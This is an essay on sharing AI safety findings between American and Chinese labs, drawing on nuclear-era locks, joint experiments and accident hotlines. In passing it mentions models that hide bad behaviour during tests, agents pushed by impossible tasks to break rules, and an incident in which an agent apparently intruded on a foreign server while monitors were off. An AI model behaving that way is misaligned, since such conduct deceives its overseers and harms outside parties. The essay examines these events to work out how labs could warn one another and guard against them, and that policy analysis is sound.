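Some researchers at American labs return to China. Wu Yonghui left Google to lead research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in late 2025. Tencent later published a system card for Hy4, a kind of document that OpenAI has produced for years. Nobody has shown that Yao was involved, but a returnee can lawfully bring a general idea of how a careful lab tests its models.

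DeepSeek has fewer such people. A 2025 study from Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked outside China, while about a quarter had some American experience. Even a DeepSeek engineer who has never left China may have classmates in California.

Joint papers are a less common tie. WIRED counted 141 papers with authors from both American and Chinese institutions among the 5,290 at NeurIPS in 2025, about 3 percent, which was close to the previous year's share. Nobody appears to have published a recent count for safety research. The number is probably small, and many of the authors are probably academics who don't know what DeepSeek or OpenAI has found internally.

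### What a former classmate can say

Suppose an engineer at the San Francisco lab studied at Tsinghua with someone who now works at the lab in Hangzhou. The San Francisco lab has published a short notice about models that hide behaviour during tests. The table covers the case where both engineers want to obey the law and their contracts.

| Message to Hangzhou | Can the engineer send it? |
|---|---|
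| "Have you seen this notice?" | Yes, because it is public |
| "I think this is serious, and here is why." | Yes, if the reasons are public too |
| "This is what the second paragraph means." | Yes, if the explanation adds nothing confidential |
| "Our next model does it as well." | Only with the company's permission |
| "These are the settings we used." | Only with permission, and perhaps a licence if the recipient is Z.ai |

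Talking in a San Francisco café would not necessarily avoid export controls, because the deemed export rule can cover what an American engineer shows a Chinese engineer inside the United States.

Hardly anyone noticed the ROME incident for nine weeks. Messages that engineers are free to send might have shortened that time. A member of the team could have written to a friend at Google on the first day and suggested reading page 15, without revealing anything confidential.

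A friend can also make a warning easier to believe. In the earlier calculation, a rival's warning raised the Hangzhou lab's belief in a hazard only from 10 to 25 percent, because the lab put the chance of a false warning at 30 percent. If a trusted classmate vouches for the warning and the lab therefore lowers that chance to 5 percent, its belief rises to 67 percent. If the lab also runs the published test and finds the hazard, its belief reaches 97 percent.

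Those numbers depend on the classmate knowing something. An engineer who has only read the notice can't add much to it except judgment. One who has seen the unpublished results can vouch for it with authority, but even saying "I would run this before your next release" may then reveal more than the company intended. A good employer would tell staff in advance which public notices they may recommend and how strongly.

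### American pressure on researchers

In November 2018 the Justice Department started the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage and trade secret theft. Prosecutors soon brought many cases against academics who had allegedly failed to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review found in late 2021 that nearly 90 percent of the 148 people charged were of Chinese heritage and that only about a quarter had been convicted. In the best-known case, prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, and dropped the case a year later.

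The department ended the programme in February 2022, partly because it was seen as biased. By then, many scientists had learned from it that ordinary contact with China could ruin them. Xie Yu of Princeton and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities that winter, and 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers. In September 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create a successor programme, but the bill did not become law.

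In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets while working with Chinese firms. The evidence against him was that he had copied more than a thousand confidential files. No one's ancestry is evidence of theft, so a company that wants to find thieves can look for unusual downloads among all its employees. If it watches people with Chinese names instead, it will miss other thieves and frighten honest staff out of sending a public link.

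According to the Financial Times, several American AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, had tightened their vetting of staff and recruits by mid-2024 because of concern about Chinese espionage. The companies have good reason to protect their model weights. But a researcher who has been through such vetting may decide not to send even a harmless email to someone in Beijing, to avoid having to explain it.

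Visa restrictions limit in-person contact. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that Washington connects to China's military. In May 2025 the State Department promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but three months later President Trump spoke of welcoming 600,000 Chinese students. This inconsistency makes research visits hard to plan. NeurIPS added a second site in Mexico City in 2025, partly for people who could not get into the United States.

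### Chinese pressure on researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, for fear that they might give away secrets or be detained. Those who went anyway were to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. In March 2025, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

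If DeepSeek's engineers need approval to travel, the authorities decide whether they can accept the 2026 invitation to New York and meet Altman and Amodei, and perhaps what they say there. There is no evidence that travel rules explain DeepSeek's absence from the list of speakers. Online contact remains possible, but an engineer who has handed in a passport will probably be careful about emails too.

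Chan told the Brookings audience that official dialogue matters because it gives people in China a "green light from the top". This permission may be the most practical benefit of government talks. A Chinese researcher could then answer an American's technical question and, if asked about it, point to a policy that encouraged the exchange.

Some Americans have given Beijing reasons to be suspicious of such contact. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the American embassy, who argued that talks help Washington see China's successes and failures in AI. She also spoke of understanding China's vulnerabilities and how to "exploit" them. She was defending dialogue to an American audience, and governments on both sides surely hope to learn something from it. But a security officer in Beijing could use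 her remarks to argue against letting a DeepSeek engineer attend the next workshop.

### How far can anyone rely on informal contact?

Informal contact works best at the steps where publication tends to fail. A friend can make sure the right engineer reads a notice, explain any odd term in it, and say whether people at other labs take it seriously. This needs no treaty or secure line and can happen within an hour of publication.

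Personal ties also work very unevenly. A warning might reach Moonshot because two people shared an office ten years ago, and miss Xiaomi because no such pair exists. If one of them changes jobs or gets nervous, the connection is lost, and nobody else at either company may know it existed. The formal dialogues similarly depend on a few people. Bengio, Yao, Zhang and Russell founded them and were still the leading names in London, and Bengio also chairs the international report and briefed the Security Council.

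The burden of carrying warnings falls mostly on people of Chinese origin, who are the most likely to have the necessary language skills and friendships, and the most likely to face suspicion in America for using them. Relying on them without protecting them would be unfair. It would also be unreliable, since a sensible person in that position might well stay quiet.

Companies could remove most of the risk to researchers who pass on warnings, with little effort. A lab could put a named person in charge of foreign safety contacts, send its public notices to a list of engineers at Chinese developers, and give its own staff written permission to discuss those notices with anyone. The Safe AI Forum already knows many of the people who belong on such a list. A researcher who forwarded a notice would then be doing an assigned job and would have a record of it, and a colleague could take over if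 that researcher left.

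## What did the United States share about nuclear weapons safety?

The United States told the Soviet Union in the early 1960s that it was putting locks on nuclear weapons, and in the 1990s it worked closely with Russian weapons scientists on nuclear security. It refused to help China with such locks, and its work with China's weapons laboratories on less sensitive subjects ended in 1999. Judging by these cases, a rival can use a simple safety idea with almost no help, but has to work with the experts for a long time to learn anything complicated.

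### How a permissive action link works

A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that stops people from arming a nuclear weapon without an authorised code. In a prototype that American weapons scientists described in 1961, a small decoder sat deep inside the weapon, and a cable connected it to a socket near the surface. The decoder interrupted the arming circuits until someone sent the right code through the socket. A thief would have had to take the weapon apart to bypass the decoder. Later versions allowed only a few wrong codes and could permanently disable a weapon if someone tampered with it.

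The first PALs were meant mainly for weapons stationed with allies. Around 1960, American inspectors at an airfield in Germany or Turkey found an aircraft ready for take-off, with American nuclear weapons on board and a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave, and Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

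President Kennedy stopped sending nuclear weapons to NATO allies until there were plans to fit the weapons with permissive action links (PALs), according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. Officials worried about an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one". The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (June 1962) committed the government to buying PALs for all nuclear weapons at NATO commands, including those meant for American forces.

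The same reasoning applied to Soviet weapons. A missile fired by a rogue Soviet officer could kill millions of Americans and start a war that neither government wanted. A lock on that missile would protect Americans without making the warhead more powerful or more accurate. The lock could still help the Soviet military a little. American commanders had resisted PALs, and accepted them partly because they could spread locked weapons across more bases without losing control of them.

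### What the Soviet Union heard

In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the new locks on American nuclear weapons in a speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He explained what they were for and roughly how they worked, but gave no circuit diagrams or details of how to prevent tampering. Soviet engineers who had built hydrogen bombs could presumably design an electrical lock once they knew the Americans thought it worthwhile.

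There is much better evidence that the United States sent this message than that it changed anything in the Soviet Union. By one account, American officials offered to share more about PALs in 1971, and the Soviets weren't interested. Thomas Reed, a former secretary of the US Air Force, wrote that the Soviets never had PALs and relied on "people watching people who watched still other people". But a former Soviet general, Anatoly Gribkov, implied that they had technical controls at some point. Even if he is right, Soviet leaders had their own reasons to fear disobedient officers and might have ordered locks without hearing from McNaughton. So the PAL case shows that a government can safely tell its enemy about a safety device, but it is weak evidence that the enemy will use it.

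The Americans were slow to use PALs themselves. In 1974, during a quarrel between two NATO members, the defense secretary discovered that many smaller nuclear weapons in Europe still had no PALs. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the unlock code for the Minuteman missiles was eight zeros for years. The Air Force disputes this. If Blair is right, the Air Force had the lock but didn't really use it, much as OpenAI had monitors it wasn't running before the Hugging Face intrusion.

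### Working with Soviet and Russian scientists

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists went to each other's nuclear test sites for the Joint Verification Experiment. The two governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but hadn't ratified it, partly because they disagreed about how to check the size of an explosion. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred to measure the tremors from a distance. The scientists tried both methods on an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one in Kazakhstan in September. Both countries ratified the treaty in 1990.

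In the experiment, weapons scientists from both countries worked side by side on a narrow task, after their governments agreed on what each side could measure. The experiment didn't make any weapon safer, but some of the scientists worked together again after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, when Russia could barely pay the people who guarded its nuclear material.

Siegfried Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, first visited Russia's two main weapons laboratories in 1992. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the American and Russian laboratories cooperated as peers. They found that joint work in basic science could build enough trust to work on more sensitive subjects, such as protecting nuclear material from theft. In December 1994, the two governments agreed to exchange technical information on the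 safety and security of warheads.

Two circumstances made this easier than it would be for AI companies today. Russia urgently needed help, and the United States feared what would happen if nobody provided it. The two countries also had comparable expertise, since the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Each could learn from the other, so neither had to think of the exchange as charity.

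### China's request for PALs

Chinese specialists asked Agnew, the physicist who had told the sentry to shoot the bomb, for help with PAL technology when he visited their nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He had left Los Alamos by then and was the first Westerner to visit the site, where the specialists let him walk through their tunnels and take home rock samples. Hecker dates the visit to 1980 in one passage and to 1982 in another. Agnew took the request to Washington. According to him, officials at the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. He thought the refusal was very short-sighted.

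The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a weak reason for refusing to share permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, with China. The treaty forbids helping countries without nuclear weapons to acquire them, but it counts China as a nuclear-weapon state because China had tested a bomb before 1967. It also forbids transferring nuclear weapons or control over them to anyone, but that ban doesn't cover locks. American secrecy law was a more serious obstacle, since details of a PAL could reveal how the warhead around it worked.

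In another common account, China asked about PALs in the early 1990s, and the Clinton administration refused to answer because doing so would reveal too much about American weapon designs. Hecker mentions Chinese interest in weapons safety during that period but connects the PAL request only with Agnew's visit. China may have asked twice, or later writers may have confused the dates. In 1994, Hecker and his colleagues thought Russia might already have helped China with PALs.

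China seemed to lack other safety measures besides PALs. Hecker's group concluded in 1994 that Chinese designers had put reliability first and depended on careful handling to prevent accidents. A warhead is "one-point safe" if an accidental detonation at any single point in its conventional explosive won't cause a significant nuclear explosion, and Chinese warheads did not appear to meet this standard. China also hadn't yet adopted explosives that are hard to set off by accident. It claimed to have demonstrated such explosives in a July 1996 test, and as far as anyone knows, it did so without American help.

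### Cooperation with Chinese laboratories

Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University, did more than anyone else to connect the two countries' weapons laboratories. As a young researcher in Copenhagen, he had been a colleague of an American who later worked at Los Alamos. Yang first visited Los Alamos in 1978, and he arranged Agnew's trip to Lop Nur. In 1988 he brought five Chinese weapons scientists to New Mexico, including Yu Min, who is often called the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

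In October 1994, Hecker took four colleagues to the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which develops China's nuclear weapons. The hosts spoke openly about their work and wanted to cooperate on weapons safety, among other subjects, but didn't mention that CAEP was conducting a nuclear test at Lop Nur that week.

Hecker wanted to begin with basic science, as he had in Russia, and to include weapons safety, but the State Department limited the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and to safeguards, which track nuclear material so that nobody can divert it unnoticed. Officials from six government bodies supervised the work. Joint projects began in 1997. In June 1998, American and Chinese specialists spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials a complete system for protecting nuclear material. Hecker and his colleagues hoped that these successes would eventually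 let them discuss weapons safety, but they ran out of time.

### The Cox Report

In 1995, a Chinese informant gave the CIA documents showing that China had detailed information about the W88, an advanced American warhead. In 1998, a House of Representatives committee led by Christopher Cox began investigating transfers of American missile and space technology to China, and later turned to espionage at the weapons laboratories. The committee completed a classified report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on America's most advanced nuclear weapons.

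A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence that spring. It agreed that China had obtained secrets by espionage and that these had probably helped it develop weapons faster. The panel thought China had more likely used the secrets to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. It also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, which it said could benefit safety. By then, American officials and members of Congress were strongly discouraging such contacts, and China had broken off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories.

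Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker in 2004 that he wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw China's weapons research, would agree only if an American official stated in writing that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. The Bush administration would accept the first statement but not the second. Hu explained that the Cox Report had hurt Chinese scientists too, because even friends and relatives believed the scientists had stolen their achievements.

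Cooperation on safeguards continued through the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian organisation. The two countries improved security at 11 Chinese facilities holding radioactive material before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing in 2016. Hecker believes that CAEP learned some of the new methods from the civilian institute, but he cannot be sure how many it adopted. He helped build these programmes, so he may be biased in their favour. Official cooperation has since lapsed. In July, NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear risks, helped host unofficial talks on nuclear security at the training centre (NTI, 2026).

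Qian's conditions suggest a simple precaution for AI companies. If an American and a Chinese developer exchange a finding, they could agree at the time on a short record of what each sent, why it was legal and what each gained. Agreeing would be much harder after a congressional committee had accused one of them of theft.

### Ding's argument about simple and complex devices

In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), Jeffrey Ding of the ChinAI newsletter used American nuclear cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China to study when rivals can share safety technology. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the outcome depends largely on how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other.

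One country can share a simple device with another by describing the idea. Once a competent engineer knows that a coded switch can interrupt an arming circuit, the engineer can design one. A complex device also requires know-how that people learn by doing and struggle to write down, such as which components fail in a fire or how to tell a real fault from a faulty sensor. The receiving engineers have to work with people who have that knowledge, probably for years. Each side may reveal secrets to the other in that time, so neither will agree to this work without considerable trust.

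| Case | What the other side needed | How much contact there was | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962 | The idea of a coded lock | A public speech | The idea was public, but its effect is unknown |
| Soviet Union, 1988 | A way to measure explosions | Joint work at two test sites | Both methods tried, treaty ratified |
| Russia, 1990s | Better protection for nuclear material | Years of visits and projects | Extensive cooperation |
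| China, 1980 or 1982 | Help with PAL technology | One visit | Request refused |
| China, 1990s | Ways to track nuclear material | Workshops and a demonstration | Progress until 1999, then mostly civilian |

The Chinese request is good evidence for Ding's argument. The idea of a PAL had been public for almost twenty years, yet the specialists at Lop Nur still asked for help. PALs had also changed since 1962. The first ones were fairly simple switches, while the best later models were part of the warhead's electronics and could detect tampering. The United States could describe an early PAL without revealing much about the bomb, but explaining a later one would have revealed more.

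The Joint Verification Experiment is some evidence that cooperation can begin without trust. The two governments distrusted each other so much that they wanted instruments beside each other's bombs. They could still cooperate because the task was narrow, and the work created some of the trust that the laboratories relied on later.

The Chinese safeguards work suggests that a technology's sensitivity affects how easily it can be shared, separately from its complexity. Systems for tracking plutonium are complicated, and Chinese specialists spent long periods learning about them in American laboratories. But these systems reveal little about how to build a warhead, so the work could continue in civilian institutes after relations between the weapons laboratories collapsed.

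The United States could also help with a complex device without handing over its design. In the early 1970s, French scientists described their work on PALs to American colleagues, who told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans called this "negative guidance". It still required regular meetings between people who knew the subject, and the French had to reveal their own plans first.

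### Which AI findings resemble an early PAL?

Some of the most useful lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion can be stated briefly. A developer should run its monitors during internal tests and check whether its agents are working on tasks that nobody can solve. A lab in Hangzhou could apply either lesson without seeing OpenAI's code. In this way the lessons resemble the permissive action link (PAL) of 1962, a lock against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because its basic idea could also be shared without the detailed design.

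| AI safety finding | Could another lab use the idea alone? | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|
| Internal tests need monitoring | Yes | The early PAL |
| Impossible tasks can push agents to break rules | Yes | The early PAL |
| A particular training step taught a model to hide bad behaviour | Only partly, since the cause may depend on the rest of the training | The later PAL |
| A safeguard survives attempts to remove it | Probably not | The later PAL |
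| An unreleased model passes a dangerous-capability test | No, because outsiders need access to check | The Joint Verification Experiment |

Even the simple ideas get harder when engineers try to apply them. A monitor needs examples of bad behaviour, and someone has to decide which alerts deserve attention. But a developer can build a crude monitor from the idea and improve it with its own data. The first PALs were also crude, since they were combination locks.

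For the third and fourth findings, negative guidance might help. Engineers in Hangzhou could describe how they planned to remove a hidden behaviour, and the San Francisco lab could say whether it had tried that method and failed. This would save the engineers weeks of work without revealing the method that worked. The San Francisco lab's lawyers would still need to check the answer, because even "that won't work" might count as technology if the Hangzhou lab were on the Entity List.

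The last finding requires an agreed measurement. Each lab could let the other's testers run a fixed set of questions on an unreleased model in its own building and take away only the scores. That would be much less dangerous than placing instruments next to a nuclear bomb, but it would go further than OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, when they tested only each other's publicly released models. The deal they discussed in 2026 would also have excluded unreleased models.

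*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, draws a more cautious lesson from PALs. RAND accepts that the United States may again have an interest in making a competitor safer. But because technical help could also make Chinese AI more capable, it considers risk management procedures and incident reporting less risky subjects. It also argues that contact between experts now could make cooperation possible later.

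That is sensible advice for a first meeting. If it became a permanent limit, the same thing could happen as with China in the 1990s, when American officials allowed discussion of the safest subjects and put off weapons safety until it was too late. The simple findings above are technical, but they reveal so little that a lab could share them from the start.

### Where the comparison fails

In 1962 the US government controlled American knowledge about PALs, and the Soviet government controlled every Soviet weapon. Kennedy's officials could decide that making Soviet weapons safer justified a speech about PALs, and no American company would lose customers over it. Today OpenAI and Anthropic own most of what they know about their models' faults. They could lose customers by sharing it, while everyone would benefit from a safer DeepSeek. A message to China would also have to reach many competing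 developers instead of one government.

AI models are also much easier to copy than bombs. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while models spread cheaply once their weights are public. A PAL works because the weapon stays in one place and a thief can't easily open it. Some researchers have proposed "permissive action links for AI", but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study it at leisure and remove a software lock. The idea suits closed models better, because the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and can switch the model off.

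The ease of copying software also helps safety measures spread. The United States took more than a decade to fit PALs to its weapons in Europe because technicians had to work on them one by one. A developer that has built an AI monitor can run it on every server within days. A Chinese developer could adopt a published safety tool just as quickly, without needing an American to install it.

The most serious difference between nuclear weapons and AI is probably that safety and capability overlap in AI. A PAL made weapons easier to disperse, but it could not have helped a Soviet designer build a bigger bomb. Many methods that make an AI model follow its developer's intentions also make it a better product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of training on human feedback. An American official could therefore approve of telling DeepSeek to monitor its tests but still object to sharing a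 training method that would do far more to prevent an accident.

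## How did accident notification agreements work in practice?

Washington and Moscow kept accident notification working for decades, largely by exchanging routine messages on a schedule. The system worked less well in emergencies, because a government that wanted to hide an accident could still delay reporting it. The United States and China have had a hotline since 1998, but Beijing did not answer it during some of the worst crises between them.

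In an incident notification, one party tells another that a specified kind of event has happened or may have happened. This requires much less of the sender than the technical help Chinese specialists wanted at Lop Nur, because the sender doesn't have to explain how to prevent the event or even what caused it.

### The hotline and the 1971 agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent messages by commercial telegram. The ambassador later recalled hoping the telegraph company's messenger wouldn't stop on the way to chat with a girl, according to *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024). In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, a direct text link between their leaders. President Johnson used it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, after Israeli forces attacked an American ship. He told the Soviet premier that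 the American aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

The hotline gave leaders a way to talk but did not require them to report anything. The Accidents Measures Agreement, which the two countries signed on September 30, 1971, added some duties.

| Article | Trigger | What the country must do | Deadline |
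|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Maintain its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of nuclear weapons | Always |
| 2 | An unexplained, accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side and try to make the weapon harmless | Immediately |
| 3 | Unidentified objects on missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of nuclear war | Notify the other side | Immediately |
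| 4 | A planned missile launch beyond its own territory towards the other country | Notify the other side | Before the launch |
| 5 | Any other unexplained nuclear incident | Avoid actions that the other side could misread; sending or requesting information is optional | None |

Article 6 makes the hotline the main channel for urgent messages and lets the two sides use diplomatic or other channels for the rest. The remaining articles provide for consultations and set no end date for the agreement.

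Neither side has to describe its safeguards, explain what went wrong or let anyone inspect the weapon. The country that has the accident also judges for itself whether the accident could create a risk of war. If an American bomber dropped an unarmed bomb on a field in Kansas, the United States could reasonably decide not to notify the Soviet Union.

### Why narrow triggers made agreement possible

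The 1971 agreement came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, early discussions showed that both sides were worried about accidental war. The delegations set up one working group on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and another on improving the hotline. Both groups had settled the major issues by the summer of 1971.

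Weapons limits were taking longer to negotiate than the accident agreement. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War*, a White House memo from August 1971, authorised the American delegation to conclude that agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. The first weapons limits followed in May 1972.

Accident notices were easier to agree on because they did not require either country to give up a weapon. They also protected the country that sent them. If a Soviet warhead went off by accident and Washington mistook the explosion for the start of an attack, the American response would fall on Soviet cities. A broader requirement, such as reporting any fault in any nuclear weapon, would have revealed where the weapons were and how well they worked, with little benefit to the sender.

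The narrow wording also made it easy for either government to defend not notifying the other. In November 1979 a training scenario made American warning computers show a large Soviet attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to President Carter within a week, by which time the press had reported the mistake. In September 1983 the Soviet warning system falsely detected five American missiles, and the Soviet government is not known to have told the United States. Article 3 arguably covered both false alarms, but each government could argue that its officers had recognised the error before there was any real risk of war.

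A better example came in October 1986, when an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda. Mikhail Gorbachev informed President Reagan within about a day. A damaged submarine on the surface so close to America would have been hard to hide, and Gorbachev was about to meet Reagan in Iceland. His government had also been widely criticized that spring for its initial silence about the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

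### Chernobyl and the 1986 convention

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl nuclear plant exploded early on April 26, 1986. Soviet authorities evacuated the nearest town the following afternoon but did not warn foreign governments. On the morning of April 28, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm with his shoes. The Swedes first suspected a leak at their own plant, but other monitoring stations were also finding radioactive material, and judging by the wind, it probably came from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, Soviet officials at first denied knowing of any accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, Soviet television announced the accident in a few sentences.

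The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, adopted the *Convention on early notification of a nuclear accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. The treaty applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that may cross a border and affect safety in another country. The responsible government must notify the countries at risk and the IAEA "forthwith", giving the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must promptly follow up with what it knows about the cause, the amount and composition of the release, and the weather affecting its spread. It can give these details in confidence. Each country must also keep a point of contact available at all times.

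Under the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, notification is optional for accidents that stay within one country and for those involving nuclear weapons, which are not on the convention's list of covered activities. China signed the convention the day it opened for signature, and the United States is also a party, so the two governments already have a duty to warn each other about one kind of technological accident.

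Countries do not always admit to an accident, even when others detect it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe picked up ruthenium-106, a radioactive by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large plant for processing used fuel, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. The amounts over Europe were too small to harm people, so even a country that admitted to the release could have argued that the convention did not require it to notify anyone.

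The convention also covers only accidents, not the faults that might cause them. Chernobyl's control rods, which operators lowered into the reactor to shut it down, could briefly increase its power instead. Soviet specialists had seen this happen during tests at a reactor in Lithuania in 1983, but the designers did not correct it at Chernobyl in time, and the operators apparently did not understand the danger. Even if the convention had existed in 1983, it would not have required the Soviet Union to report that result.

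### The centres that send routine messages

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. US Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had backed a more ambitious plan, in which the centers would also discuss nuclear doctrine and help manage incidents of nuclear terrorism. The final version was narrower, partly because the Soviet delegation wanted the centers to deal strictly with nuclear matters, according to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023).

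According to the short history in the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, the centres' main job was to carry the notices that other agreements required, and they were not meant to manage crises. The Americans wrote in English and the Soviets in Russian, and both sent their messages by satellite fax on terminals of the same make and model. Messages were confidential unless both sides agreed otherwise. Either side could also send an extra message as a sign of goodwill.

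The American centre is in the State Department. The department's page *NRRC Watch Center* describes three eight-hour shifts a day, with a Russian speaker always on duty and written procedures for handling each notice. Governments agree on the format and contents of these notices in advance, so an officer can send one without asking a superior whether it is a good time to contact Moscow.

The centres exchanged about 1,800 messages in their first year. Between 2017 and 2022 the American centre handled nearly 12,900 notices under New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Over the same period it recorded only 76 service and miscellaneous messages, not counting the tests staff run on the Russian line every two hours, and 26 notices about cyber incidents, probably the closest category to an AI agent breaking into a foreign server.

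Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare two emergencies to show what this routine can achieve. On September 11, 2001, the United States put its forces on high alert after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon and cut the usual military link to Russia. The deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was "not directed at Russia". In 1995, Norwegian scientists warned the Russian foreign ministry of an upcoming research rocket launch, but the warning never reached the officers watching for missiles. President Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases used to order a nuclear strike.

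In 1995 the Norwegians followed the agreed procedure, but their message got lost inside the Russian government. A notice sent to the Russian centre would probably have had a better chance of getting through, because the centre is part of the defence ministry. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented a war. Gottemoeller is a former American arms control official and has good reason to think well of the centres.

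The centres kept working when relations collapsed, though with much less to do. Russia suspended New START in February 2023, and the United States kept sending notices under the treaty on its own until June. American officials expected Russian notices to fall to less than a tenth of their 2019 level (Hammer, *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, *TIME*, 2023). Both sides continued to test the line and announce missile launches. The American centre was still working around the clock in December 2024 (Gamberini, *INSS visits National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center*, 2024). New START expired in February 2026 (AP, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026), so the centres have permanently lost their main source of traffic. Regular testing can keep a line open for years, but the two sides learn little from it unless another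 agreement gives them something to report.

### The American and Chinese record

The United States and China set up a hotline between their leaders in 1998 and one between their militaries, the Defense Telephone Link, in 2008. The military link is slow because callers have to schedule 48 hours in advance, according to Karson and Koh.

| Year | Event | What happened to the contact |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | Hotline calls unanswered |
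| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan Island | Hotline calls unanswered |
| 2020 | China fears an American attack before the US election | The top American general reportedly reassures his counterpart over the military link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Military link unused; China cancels several military dialogues |
| 2023 | A Chinese balloon crosses the United States and an American fighter shoots it down | Military link unused |

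China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not speak to President Clinton until about a week after the Belgrade bombing, following large protests outside the American embassy in Beijing. Clinton could still apologize then, but a warning about an attack in progress would have come far too late.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, also from 1998, brings naval and air officers together to discuss safety at sea and review past encounters, but it isn't an emergency line. It did not prevent the Hainan collision three years later, in which the Chinese pilot died. China cancelled the talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, and they resumed in 2024. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and again in Shanghai in November, when they reviewed how both sides had followed the rules for encounters between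 ships and aircraft. Knowing those rules may help pilots avoid emergencies that would require the hotline.

Military contacts were fairly good in late 2026. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026) reports that China's defence ministry described an "in-depth exchange of views". The American account, Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), adds that the officers discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate.

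Such progress can stop quickly, as it did in nuclear talks. The United States and China met to discuss nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents announced a new dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps for managing them, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

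### Why doesn't China pick up?

One explanation is that China refuses to communicate as a form of protest. Karson and Koh describe the cancelled dialogues of 2022 as retaliation for Pelosi's visit, and the unused military link as part of the same signal. If they are right, a better phone line would not help, because refusing to answer it would be an even stronger protest.

Chinese officials may also be unable to answer until their leaders have decided what to say. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe a government that isn't used to routine messages being sent without constant oversight by superiors. An officer who answers the phone an hour after a collision could contradict the position the leadership adopts the next day, so the safest choice is not to answer. If this is the reason, agreeing on the format and contents of notices in advance could help a great deal.

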